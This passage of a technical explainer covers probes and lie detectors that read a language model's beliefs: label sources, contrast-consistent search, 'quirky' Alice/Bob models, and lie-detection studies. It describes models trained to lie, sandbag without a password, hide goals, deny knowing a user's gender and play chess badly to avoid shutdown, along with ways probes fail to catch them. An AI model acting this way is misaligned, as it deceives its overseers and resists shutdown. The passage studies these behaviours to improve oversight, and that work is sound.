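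The game also separates the truth only from the prescribed answer. It has no cases in which the model is honestly mistaken about the bit, so even the mixed probes could be reading belief. To separate belief from truth, the training set needs claims that the model gets wrong. The possible sources of labels treat those claims quite differently:

| Source of the labels | Label for a false claim the model believes | Main weakness |
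|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | False | Scarce for hard questions |
| Human judgement | True if people share the mistake | Passes human errors on to the probe |
| The model's own answers | True | Builds in the model's errors |
| No labels | None | May find some other feature |

### Human errors as shared errors

Most truth labels are somebody's judgement. Models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they can pick up people's mistakes. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early language model, would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A labeller who shared that misconception would label the claim true, so a probe that read the model's belief would match the label and appear to be correct.

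The effect on a probe can be surprisingly large. In the earlier example of a thousand claims with 100 false beliefs, suppose the labellers share some of these mistakes but make no others (the numbers are again illustrative).

| False beliefs the labellers share | Belief-reader's score against the labels | Truth-reader's score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 40 | 94% | 96% |
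| 60 | 96% | 94% |

If the labellers share more than half of the model's mistakes, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs will fit their labels better than one that tracks the truth. Training will then tend to favour the belief probe, which will also score higher on a test set from the same labellers. Random labelling errors do less harm because the activations don't predict them, so they don't pull the probe towards a particular wrong target.

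A human simulator, here a probe that predicts the labellers' opinions, would score 100 per cent in every row. Friedl and colleagues study agents that learn from feedback on their answers. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that gives the best-scoring answers under any change of circumstances, will simulate the evaluator. A linear probe isn't an agent of that kind, and it may not be able to predict the labellers' mistakes from the activations. But if the labels contain predictable errors, training still favours a probe that reproduces them.

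As precautions, Christiano and colleagues suggest using labellers who are likely to make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely carefully labelled data. They also suggest training several different reporters and treating an action as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that simulates people is unlikely to raise an alarm that people wouldn't raise themselves. This check stops working if the reporters are trained to raise alarms, or to differ from one another for the sake of it.

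### From easy questions to hard ones

Careful labelling is easiest on questions that people can answer, but the overseer wants the probe for questions they can't. The natural plan is to train on easy questions and hope that the probe will also work on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents the situation and translating that representation may be the simplest way to answer. But they object that the human simulator would fit the easy questions just as well.

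In one proposal for getting better labels, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits one of them, while the observers think of three others and see nothing wrong. The operator's label is right, and a reporter that simulates the observers gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked all 100 weaknesses, would still match every label. It would fail later, when an AI exploited some physical effect that no person had heard of.

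Another proposal has AI assistants teach people enough to understand such attacks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough even if the assistants were honest, because the predictor may acquire knowledge through training much faster than anyone can explain it. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person the assistants could produce and miss whatever that person did not understand. A third proposal gives people the best predictive model that a computer search can find, but that model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond.

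Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. They prove that a training method with no preference among agents that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, an agent learns from an engineer's correct verdicts on pieces of code and is then given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training data don't determine whether the agent will predict that the code is faulty or that the engineer would approve it.

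The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it applies to methods that use only the model's behaviour. Fitting a linear probe favours some solutions over others, because a flat boundary between activations can't represent everything. If the model represents the truth of a statement in a simple way, a linear probe may well find that representation and carry over to hard questions. Christiano and colleagues agree that the case is easy when a single neuron holds the answer, but they worry about cases where familiar human concepts correspond to something very complicated inside the model.

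### Letting the model make the labels

The model's answers to the neutral questions that Ren and colleagues use to measure belief can also serve as training labels. This method needs no expert and works on questions of any difficulty. But in a neutral setting the model's output matches its belief, so a probe trained only there could be detecting either one. The training set therefore also needs activations from situations in which the model misreports, labeled with its neutral answers. Smith and colleagues' objection implies that some of these labels will still be wrong if the pressure to misreport changes what the model believes.

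Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole set of claims at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for labels that make sense together. It gives each possible set of labels, *D*, a score:

*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. *I* counts logical contradictions, such as marking two solutions to the same problem as correct when their final answers differ, and *α* sets the balance between the two. Without *I*, the method could score well by giving every claim the same label. The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't,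 so that it can recover from early mistakes.

The researchers then trained models on these labels. On sets of common misconceptions and grade-school mathematics solutions, the results matched those from training on the correct labels. They also tried the method on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task models do better than people. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time on the test examples. The method reached 80 per cent, the same as training on the correct labels.

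This is good evidence that a model's own labels can bring out knowledge that human labels would obscure. However, the method favors labels that are consistent with one another, and a model's mistakes can be consistent too. A model that believes a set of related superstitions could label them all true without contradiction. One in five answers about the blog posts was still wrong, and the search doesn't show which ones. The labels also have to match a concept that is already natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance at choosing the poems they preferred.

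### Doing without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns helped to invent, fits a probe without labels. It runs each question through the model twice, once with "Yes" added and once with "No", and records the activations. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" example, and likewise for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the added word. It then searches for a direction that gives the two halves of each pair opposite, confident scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 meet this requirement, but 0.9 and 0.9 contradict each other, and 0.5 and 0.5 are too uncertain. A simpler alternative, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most.

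Neither method determines which end of the direction means "true". Researchers usually choose the end that scores better on questions with known answers, which reintroduces a small amount of supervision. A more serious problem is that many properties besides truth also flip when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", including whether the model believes the answer, whether the labellers agree with it, and whether anyone mentioned in the prompt does.

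Canavan, Shrivastava et al. (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much this matters. They compared CCS, PCA and label-free prompting with probes trained on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and designed the tests around conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

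In one set of tests, researchers showed the model a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem and added, as a distraction, that a professor had given one of the two answers, which they chose at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead moved most methods' accuracy by no more than five points, and changing its tense by no more than two. The methods seem to have picked up whatever stood out most to the model. The researchers also asked the model whether politicians' statements were factually correct. For every method except the combinations of many PCA probes, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

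Another set of experiments varied the share of correct examples in the training data, since in practice nobody would know it. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every mathematics solution in training was correct but, oddly, did as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect. On a more safety-relevant task, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, almost every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or lower when 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. The exception was the probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one, so training on an easy task can transfer very well to a hard one, but not reliably.

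The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These judgements have no correct answer, so a good method would give them middling scores. To test this, the researchers calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the mathematics solutions. This share is 50 per cent if a method scores both kinds of claim alike, and approaches 100 per cent if the political scores cluster in the middle. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60 per cent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. An overseer couldn't have relied on a middling score to identify questions the model couldn't answer.

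Combining many probes, or training one on both easy labels and the CCS objective, sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of these problems. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their data are artificial and that they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, as Internal Coherence Maximization does. Their main warning still seems right. People would most want a label-free method where they have no answers to check it against, so nobody would notice if it found the wrong feature. Before relying on such a probe, an overseer should at least test it on similar questions with known answers, including some on which the model's belief, popular opinion and the truth all differ.

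## Testing whether the probe ignores false outputs

A model mostly says what it believes, so ordinary questions can't show whether a probe still tracks the model's belief when the model misreports it. To test this, an evaluator finds out what the model believes, gets it to give the opposite answer, and checks whether the probe follows the belief or the answer.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a model reliably answers neutral questions by saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia. An evaluator then tells it to play a careless tour guide, and it says Sydney. If the probe reads belief, it should still score "the capital is Canberra" as true when run on the activations from the tour guide conversation. The evaluator repeats this for several hundred claims, some that the model believes and some that it disbelieves, and computes the probe's AUROC using the model's beliefs as labels. When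 every output contradicts the belief, an AUROC near 1 means the probe follows belief, and an AUROC near 0 means it follows the output.

Many researchers build lie detectors, which classify an answer as honest or dishonest, rather than truth probes, which classify a claim as true or false. On a yes/no question, the two classifications are equivalent, because a model that is lying when it answers "yes" believes "no". A lie detector that misses lies therefore fails in the same way as a truth probe that repeats the model's output. But the lie detector's test set must also include honest answers, or the detector could score perfectly by calling every answer a lie.

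The honest and dishonest answers should also differ in as little else as possible. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that work on a numerical summary of the text, not on activations. The detectors caught 89 per cent of cases of deliberate underperformance when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2 per cent when all the text came from the same model, because they had learnt to recognise which model was writing. An activation probe could pass the test in a similar way, for example by detecting the instruction to lie, so it helps to include prompts that apply the same pressure but still get a faithful answer.

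The evaluator must also decide whether to include misreports in the probe's training data. It is more informative to train the probe only on faithful answers and then test it on misreports, because an overseer can only label the kinds of misreport that somebody has thought to stage, and a model in use may produce others.

### The quirky models

Mallen and colleagues ran an early version of this test on models they had deliberately made unreliable. They assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and gave each set two answer keys, one correct and one based on a plausible but mistaken rule. The table describes five of these sets.

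| Question | Mistaken rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Check whether it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Check whether it is the region's largest city |
| Did this person write this book? | Check only the first name |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for words such as "not" and "never" |

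Errors that follow a rule make the test harder than random errors would, because a probe could learn to predict the rule's answers, just as it could learn to predict labelling mistakes.

The researchers then fine-tuned eight models (gave the finished models further training) on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. The eight were six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each quirky model learnt to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the mistaken rule when it contained "Bob".

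"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests seven kinds of linear probe by fitting them on Alice's prompts and applying them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe trained only on them could learn to track either one. The questions on which Alice and Bob disagree show which one it tracks.

Probes trained on Alice's answers in Alice's prompts mostly kept predicting her answers when the prompt named Bob. The reverse also tended to hold for probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The models therefore seem to have represented both sets of answers, regardless of which one they were about to give. This helps anyone trying to recover the truth behind a false output, but a probe trained on the wrong labels could recover Bob's mistakes instead.

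The researchers had considered that a model might represent each character's answers only in prompts that named the character. The correct answer would then have been missing from the activations whenever the model was following Bob's rule, and no probe could have recovered it.

Bob's answers may not be misreports. The evidence that a quirky model can identify the correct answer is that it gives that answer for Alice. But in several of the prompts, the question is whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital of its region, and "yes" may be a faithful answer to that. The experiment shows that a probe can ignore an output that departs from what the model can tell is correct, which is slightly different from ignoring a lie.

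### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. An arithmetic question counted as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger, and a geography question if the city had fewer people. Most of these difficulty measures only modestly predicted how well the models did, and the researchers warn against treating them as a guide to what people find difficult.

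The layer made a considerable difference. Probes on the middle layers usually kept to the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. This is what one might expect, since the last layers have to produce the next word. The researchers propose choosing the earliest layer, *l*, that does nearly as well as the best one on held-out examples from the training distribution:

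AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose the best layer scores 0.90. The threshold is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the evaluator takes the first layer that reaches it. The rule is useful because it needs no examples of false outputs. An evaluator who chose the most accurate layer on Alice's prompts might well pick one that copies the output.

The label-free methods, CCS and PCA, rarely copied the output at any layer, but they were less accurate to begin with. They did much worse when the researchers trained them on all the data, including Bob's prompts, which is how their inventors intended them to be used.

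### How much of the gap the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues report their results as a share of the gap between what the model's untruthful answers reveal and what its truthful ones do:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Both probes used the final layer. On the hard questions, the floor had an average AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on the activations from both possible answers, reached 0.79 after training only on Alice's easy questions. It therefore recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, or about 75 per cent when computed from unrounded scores. When trained on all of Alice's questions and tested on all of Bob's, the same method recovered 89 per cent.

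A probe that recovered the whole gap would have an AUROC of 0.87, so it would still rank the false claim above the true one in about 13 per cent of pairs. Some of these errors probably come from the model's false beliefs, which set the belief-error floor, but the experiment doesn't measure how many. Others may have occurred because the model had no belief about some of the hard questions, or because it represented the answer in a way that a linear probe on the final layer couldn't read.

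The gap between 0.87 and 0.79 has a different cause. When the researchers trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it reached 0.862 on the hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 they measured for Alice. So the models hadn't lost much information by following Bob's rule, but a probe trained on easy, truthful examples didn't find all the information they still had.

The share recovered can also make a weak probe look strong. In one task, the models had to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12. The ceiling was only 0.60 and the floor 0.48. The method that did best overall recovered 73 per cent of this gap, but that is an AUROC of about 0.57, hardly better than guessing. On the questions about authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, so the share recovered is meaningless. An overseer should therefore ask for the AUROC as well as the share.

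Recovery also depends on how the templates are worded. Most experiments used one template for each set of questions. When the researchers gave Mistral 7B a mixture of differently worded templates, average recovery across all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent. The best method's recovery fell only from 87 to 83 per cent, but the PCA probe's fell from 59 to 6 per cent.

The same probes can flag a suspicious example without identifying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probe scores normally varied from layer to layer on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new example departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method would not help with a model whose ordinary way of answering gives false answers only on questions that nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments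 don't cover such a model.

### Telling a lie from a gap in knowledge

The quirky-model experiment didn't check, question by question, whether the model knew the answer it failed to give. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, built five settings in which a Claude model makes false statements, and in each they looked for separate evidence that the model knew the truth.

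In one setting, Claude answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the user's purpose seems innocent and incorrectly when the user admits to planning harm. In another, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well only if the prompt contained a password. To measure honesty in both settings, they asked the model the neutral version of each question 20 times and kept the question only if at least 75 per cent of the answers were correct. They then counted the model as honest on that question if its accuracy under pressure fell by less than 20 percentage points.

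Suppose a model gets a question right 18 times out of 20 in the neutral version and 10 times out of 20 under pressure. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent, so it counts as dishonest. If it had got the neutral version right only 8 times out of 20, the researchers would have dropped the question, because a wrong answer under pressure might reflect ignorance.

Repeating the question matters because a model's answers vary even without pressure. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give different answers on two attempts half the time. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* when they measured whether models change their answers to please a user. They found that the user's hint sometimes moved the answer at random, and that they had originally labeled some of these random changes as sycophancy.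 About a quarter of the labels changed after a second model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidate lies with full information.

Even a large fall in accuracy can be hard to interpret, because the model may believe its wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility in the password model, which they had trained to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing. They quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, and its judgements separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.87. They also had the model write the user's next message, and the imagined user objected to 77 per cent of the wrong solutions but also to 40 per cent of the right ones. These results are decent evidence that the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, though the researchers don't consider them conclusive.

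Evidence that a model knows what it denies knowing is more convincing when the model uses that knowledge. The researchers trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. If the model arranges its answer as a series of news updates, as the coded instruction specified, it has evidently understood the instruction. The model's knowledge was least certain in the setting where it concealed a goal it had acquired in training, because nobody knows how well models understand their own goals.

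Across the five settings, the researchers got good results by asking the model whether a quoted transcript contained anything false. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 after some general training in honesty. Probes did worse. A probe recipe that had scored 0.964 on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.696 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tuning raised this to 0.816. The researchers stopped working on probes after poor results in two of the five settings, but they caution that more development might have helped. One of their findings supports this. In the multiple-choice setting, a single feature inside Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to correct answers and separated the lies perfectly, so the information was in the activations even though a general-purpose probe may not have found it.

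These results give any probe a baseline to beat. If the model admits a falsehood when someone quotes it back, an overseer can ask the model directly and may not need a probe. A probe becomes valuable when the model maintains the falsehood, and Wang and colleagues say they didn't put much effort into building models that would do so.

Hopkins and colleagues show that lie detectors can generalise badly to new types of lie. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including chess models that played badly to avoid a shutdown and models that hid the real reason for an answer. They then fine-tuned whole models to detect their own lies, rather than training activation probes. The average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie that appeared in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Transfer seems to have depended on surface resemblance. A detector trained on models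 that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on the chess lies, in which models also deny an ability, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

### When training puts the lie in

Instructing a model to lie is convenient, but overseers worry more about a model that has learnt during training to conceal something. *Did you lie?*, a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on such models.

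They reviewed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found most of them unsuitable for testing because there was limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, one group had trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, the model assumed that the user was a man 23 per cent of the time. A model trained to give a false answer may come to believe it or produce it by reflex, and either way the model has no contrary belief for a probe to detect.

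The starting model also matters. Llama 3.3 70B, which many researchers had used, produced false confessions to hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20 per cent of questions about them. The rate for two newer Qwen models was at most 2.5 per cent.

The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own from those two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some treat the user as a man or as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Some deliberately do badly at mathematics in English but not in other languages. Others invent citations, promote themselves, avoid helping with anything that harms animals, or overpraise work if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic.

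To make each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's answers under those instructions. They lightly edited the answers with another model, then trained on them with the instructions removed. They discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. In one example, a model translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine endings. When the user asks directly, it reasons that it knows her gender but should deny it, and denies it.

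This isn't quite enough, because a model could have learnt to write such reasoning without the reasoning having any effect. The researchers therefore tested the gender and mathematics models on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter but wasn't mentioned. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60 per cent of cases for one Qwen version and 78 per cent for the other. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems. The researchers wouldn't expect 100 per cent even from a model that consistently held the belief, since a model can often answer such questions acceptably without using it.

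The researchers tried two probes. The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, averages its score over the words of the model's answer. The researchers' own "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply to a question about whether it has just lied. A third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions posed after the suspected lie. The researchers fitted all three separately for each model, using simple lies they had prompted.

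The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

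The prompted lies came from a broad set of trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. Across 31 models, all the detectors tended to catch these lies better in more capable models. They all did much worse on the trained lies. A separate model that read the written reasoning still reached 0.82, though partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

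The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance while its AUROC was still 0.75, so part of the problem is the threshold. The probe tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. An overseer who has to accept or reject each answer must choose a threshold in advance, and a respectable AUROC doesn't show that the chosen threshold will work.

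The researchers also instructed a Qwen model that hadn't been trained to hide its belief about the user's gender to do so. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 here as well, so it seems to fail on this type of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training caused its drop.

The low scores in *Did you lie?* are compatible with the quirky-model results, in which Mallen and colleagues also trained models to give false answers and their probes did well. They trained and tested those probes on the same kind of question, changing only the name and the difficulty. The probes in *Did you lie?* had to transfer from lies about simple facts, such as which country a city is in, to denials about the user or the model's own habits. This is a much larger shift, and probably a more realistic one. The low scores therefore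 show that the probes failed to transfer, but they don't establish that the activations lacked the information.

Another reason for caution is that all 13 models come from two closely related starting models. Training them on answers to written instructions may also have made them resemble models that are following instructions, and a model that learnt to lie for its own reasons might represent its lies differently. The researchers also did not train any model to evade the detectors.

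A more basic problem is that testing a probe on lies already requires a way to detect them, because researchers have to show what the model believes before they can call a statement a lie. Every test of this kind therefore leaves out the lies that nobody knows how to expose. Those lies could also be the hardest for a probe to detect, but nobody can check whether they are.

### When a model plays a part

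Role-play raises the opposite worry, that the prompt might change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues' objection suggests this could happen when, for example, a model speaking as Charles Darwin says that the aether carries light waves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 characters, ten historical figures and five general types from the same eras. For each character, they wrote 240 claims that are false today, 120 that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the claims are false, a difference between the two groups can't come from their actual truth.

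The researchers fitted a probe on ordinary true and false statements and rescaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character about 98 per cent of the time, but the probe's score for false claims the character would accept rose by only 0.05.

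The models' behaviour was largely consistent with the probe's results. When the researchers had a model assert one of these claims and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim only 14 per cent of the time, often backing down while staying in character. It used the claim in later reasoning about 35 per cent of the time. So the models seem to have made these claims mostly as part of playing a character, without believing them.

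A model tuned on harmful medical advice behaved differently. Such training can make a model endorse harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The probe's score rose by 0.28 for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. Across a wider set of false claims, the model stood by them 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. This contrast is useful because a probe whose score never changed would also pass a role-play test. Here the score barely changed when only the model's words had changed, but rose when its wider behaviour had changed too, as it should if the probe reads belief.

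The comparison is imperfect because the rise of 0.28 comes from the two types of claim that moved most, while neutral claims hardly moved. Models trained more intensively on a character, using a written description of its outlook, are harder to classify. They defended the character's false claims 62 per cent of the time, more often than the harmful-advice model defended its own, but the probe's score rose by only 0.12. Among individual claims, a higher probe score correlated only weakly (0.21) with willingness to defend the claim.

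Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than to belief. They mostly measured activations while the model read a claim in the user's message, not while it was asserting the claim itself, although a check with the claim in the model's own turn gave similar results. A simple rule for choosing the layer may not work across models and setups. In their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain text worked on chat messages only in the deeper layers and did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. In the quirky models, the later layers were less reliable.

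### What a pass establishes

Suppose, for illustration, that a probe follows the model's belief in all 300 conflict cases tested. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1 per cent of similar cases. Most of the uncertainty is about whether new cases will be similar. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on a model instructed to hide the user's gender but much worse on models trained to do so, and Hopkins and colleagues' detectors were nearly perfect on familiar types of lie. A sensible test would therefore keep at least one type of misreport, and one way of producing it, out of the probe's training data, and would fix the threshold before anyone looks at the results.

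A probe that passed such a test would protect an overseer against a model that knows the right answer but gives a different one. Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false because, in their view, these are exactly the falsehoods that someone could in principle detect using the model alone. For the same reason, they use test questions the model can answer correctly. As with the thousand claims after filtering, passing the test therefore doesn't show whether the probe tracks the model's belief or the truth.

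## Testing whether the probe follows belief or truth when they differ

To test whether a probe follows the model's belief or the truth, an evaluator needs cases where the two differ. The evaluator can collect mistakes the model already makes or train a false belief into the model.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers many questions and then judges whether each of its answers is correct. Lu sorts the answers into four groups:

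| | The model endorses its answer | The model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

If self-judgement measures belief, a wrong answer that the model endorses is an honest mistake. When the model rejects its own right answer, it has misreported its belief, even though the answer is true. It need not have intended to mislead, because models sample their words partly at random and so sometimes give an answer they then reject.

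The model's judgement of its own answers matches the truth in groups A and D, so only groups B and C can show whether a probe follows truth or belief. A probe that follows truth should score correct answers the model rejected above incorrect answers it endorsed, and one that follows belief should do the opposite. A probe that detects only that the model gave the answer should score both groups about the same.

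### Collecting the conflict cases

Lu tested four openly available models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) on 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character in a given film. The mathematics problems take several steps of reasoning, while the film questions only require recalling a name, so a direction that works on both is unlikely to depend on the subject.

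Each model answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions on which it gave at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random. In a separate turn, Lu showed the same model the question and each answer again and asked for a yes or no to "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept the pair only if the model's probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the question about belief, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a "yes" that the model was about to write.

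These are the numbers of answers that remained in three of the eight combinations of model and subject:

| Model and subject | Right, endorsed | Right, rejected | Wrong, endorsed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 624 | 915 | 358 | 1,181 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 927 | 1,853 | 293 | 2,487 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 2,139 | 168 | 1,719 | 588 |

### Separating correctness from self-judgement

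Write *μ*A for the average activation of the answers in group A, and likewise for the other groups. A conventional probe might use the difference between right answers that the model endorses and wrong ones that it rejects:

*W*mix = *μ*A − *μ*D

This mixes two contrasts. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers, separately for right and wrong ones, and averages the two differences. The correctness direction compares right with wrong answers, separately for endorsed and rejected ones:

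*W*self-judgement = [(*μ*A − *μ*B) + (*μ*C − *μ*D)] / 2

*W*correctness = [(*μ*A − *μ*C) + (*μ*B − *μ*D)] / 2

Adding them gives *μ*A − *μ*D, so the conventional contrast is exactly the sum of the two.

The earlier illustrative two-entry example shows the difference if the first entry (3 or −3) now stands for the model's verdict and the second (1 or −1) for correctness. The self-judgement direction is then (6, 0), the correctness direction is (0, 2) and the mixed direction is (6, 2). The mixed direction has the same proportions as the earlier probe and makes the same error. It scores a wrong answer that the model endorses, (3, −1), at 16 and a right answer that the model rejects, (−3, 1), at −16. The correctness direction ranks the right answer higher, with scores of −2 for the wrong answer and 2 for the right one.

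In this example the correctness direction would work perfectly, but it could fail on another subject if the entries that distinguished right answers in mathematics responded to something else in questions about films. Lu therefore fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the conflict cases from the other.

### What transferred

Lu also fitted a simple correctness probe, the average activation of all right answers minus the average of all wrong ones, without using self-judgement. In the table, the column for this probe gives the chance that it ranks a wrong answer the model endorsed above a right answer the model rejected. The next column gives the AUROC of the self-judgement direction against self-judgement, and the last gives the AUROC of the correctness direction against the truth. All figures are averages over the layers from 40 to 80 per cent of the model's depth.

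| Model | Transfer | Correctness labels alone: mistake ranked higher | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
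| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films to mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The probe fitted only on correctness labels ranked the mistakes higher in all eight transfers, scoring below 0.5 each time, although the 95 per cent interval for OLMo from films to mathematics just includes 0.5. Its training labels were all correct, yet it still followed the model's verdict when that verdict was wrong. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases.

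In Llama's transfer from mathematics to films, the film questions supplied 1,853 right answers that the model rejected and 293 wrong answers that it endorsed. When one answer is drawn at random from each group, the self-judgement direction scores the wrong answer higher 82 per cent of the time (AUROC 0.823). The correctness direction also scores the wrong answer higher, in 78 per cent of pairs, so its AUROC for ranking right answers higher is only 0.222. Lu summarises each transfer by subtracting the second AUROC from the first, which here gives 0.601.

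This row is the most worrying of the eight because Llama's correctness direction had worked in mathematics, where it ranked correct but rejected answers above mistakes on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.693. An evaluator who tested it only on mathematics would have had good reason to think it tracked truth. In the other seven combinations of model and subject, the correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 even on the subject Lu fitted it on.

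Adding conflict cases to the training data was suggested earlier as a remedy for labels that fit both belief and truth. The correctness direction gives groups B and C as much weight as groups A and D, but it still reversed on a new subject. Conflict cases from one subject may therefore not determine whether a probe will follow belief or truth on another.

### What the reversal leaves intact

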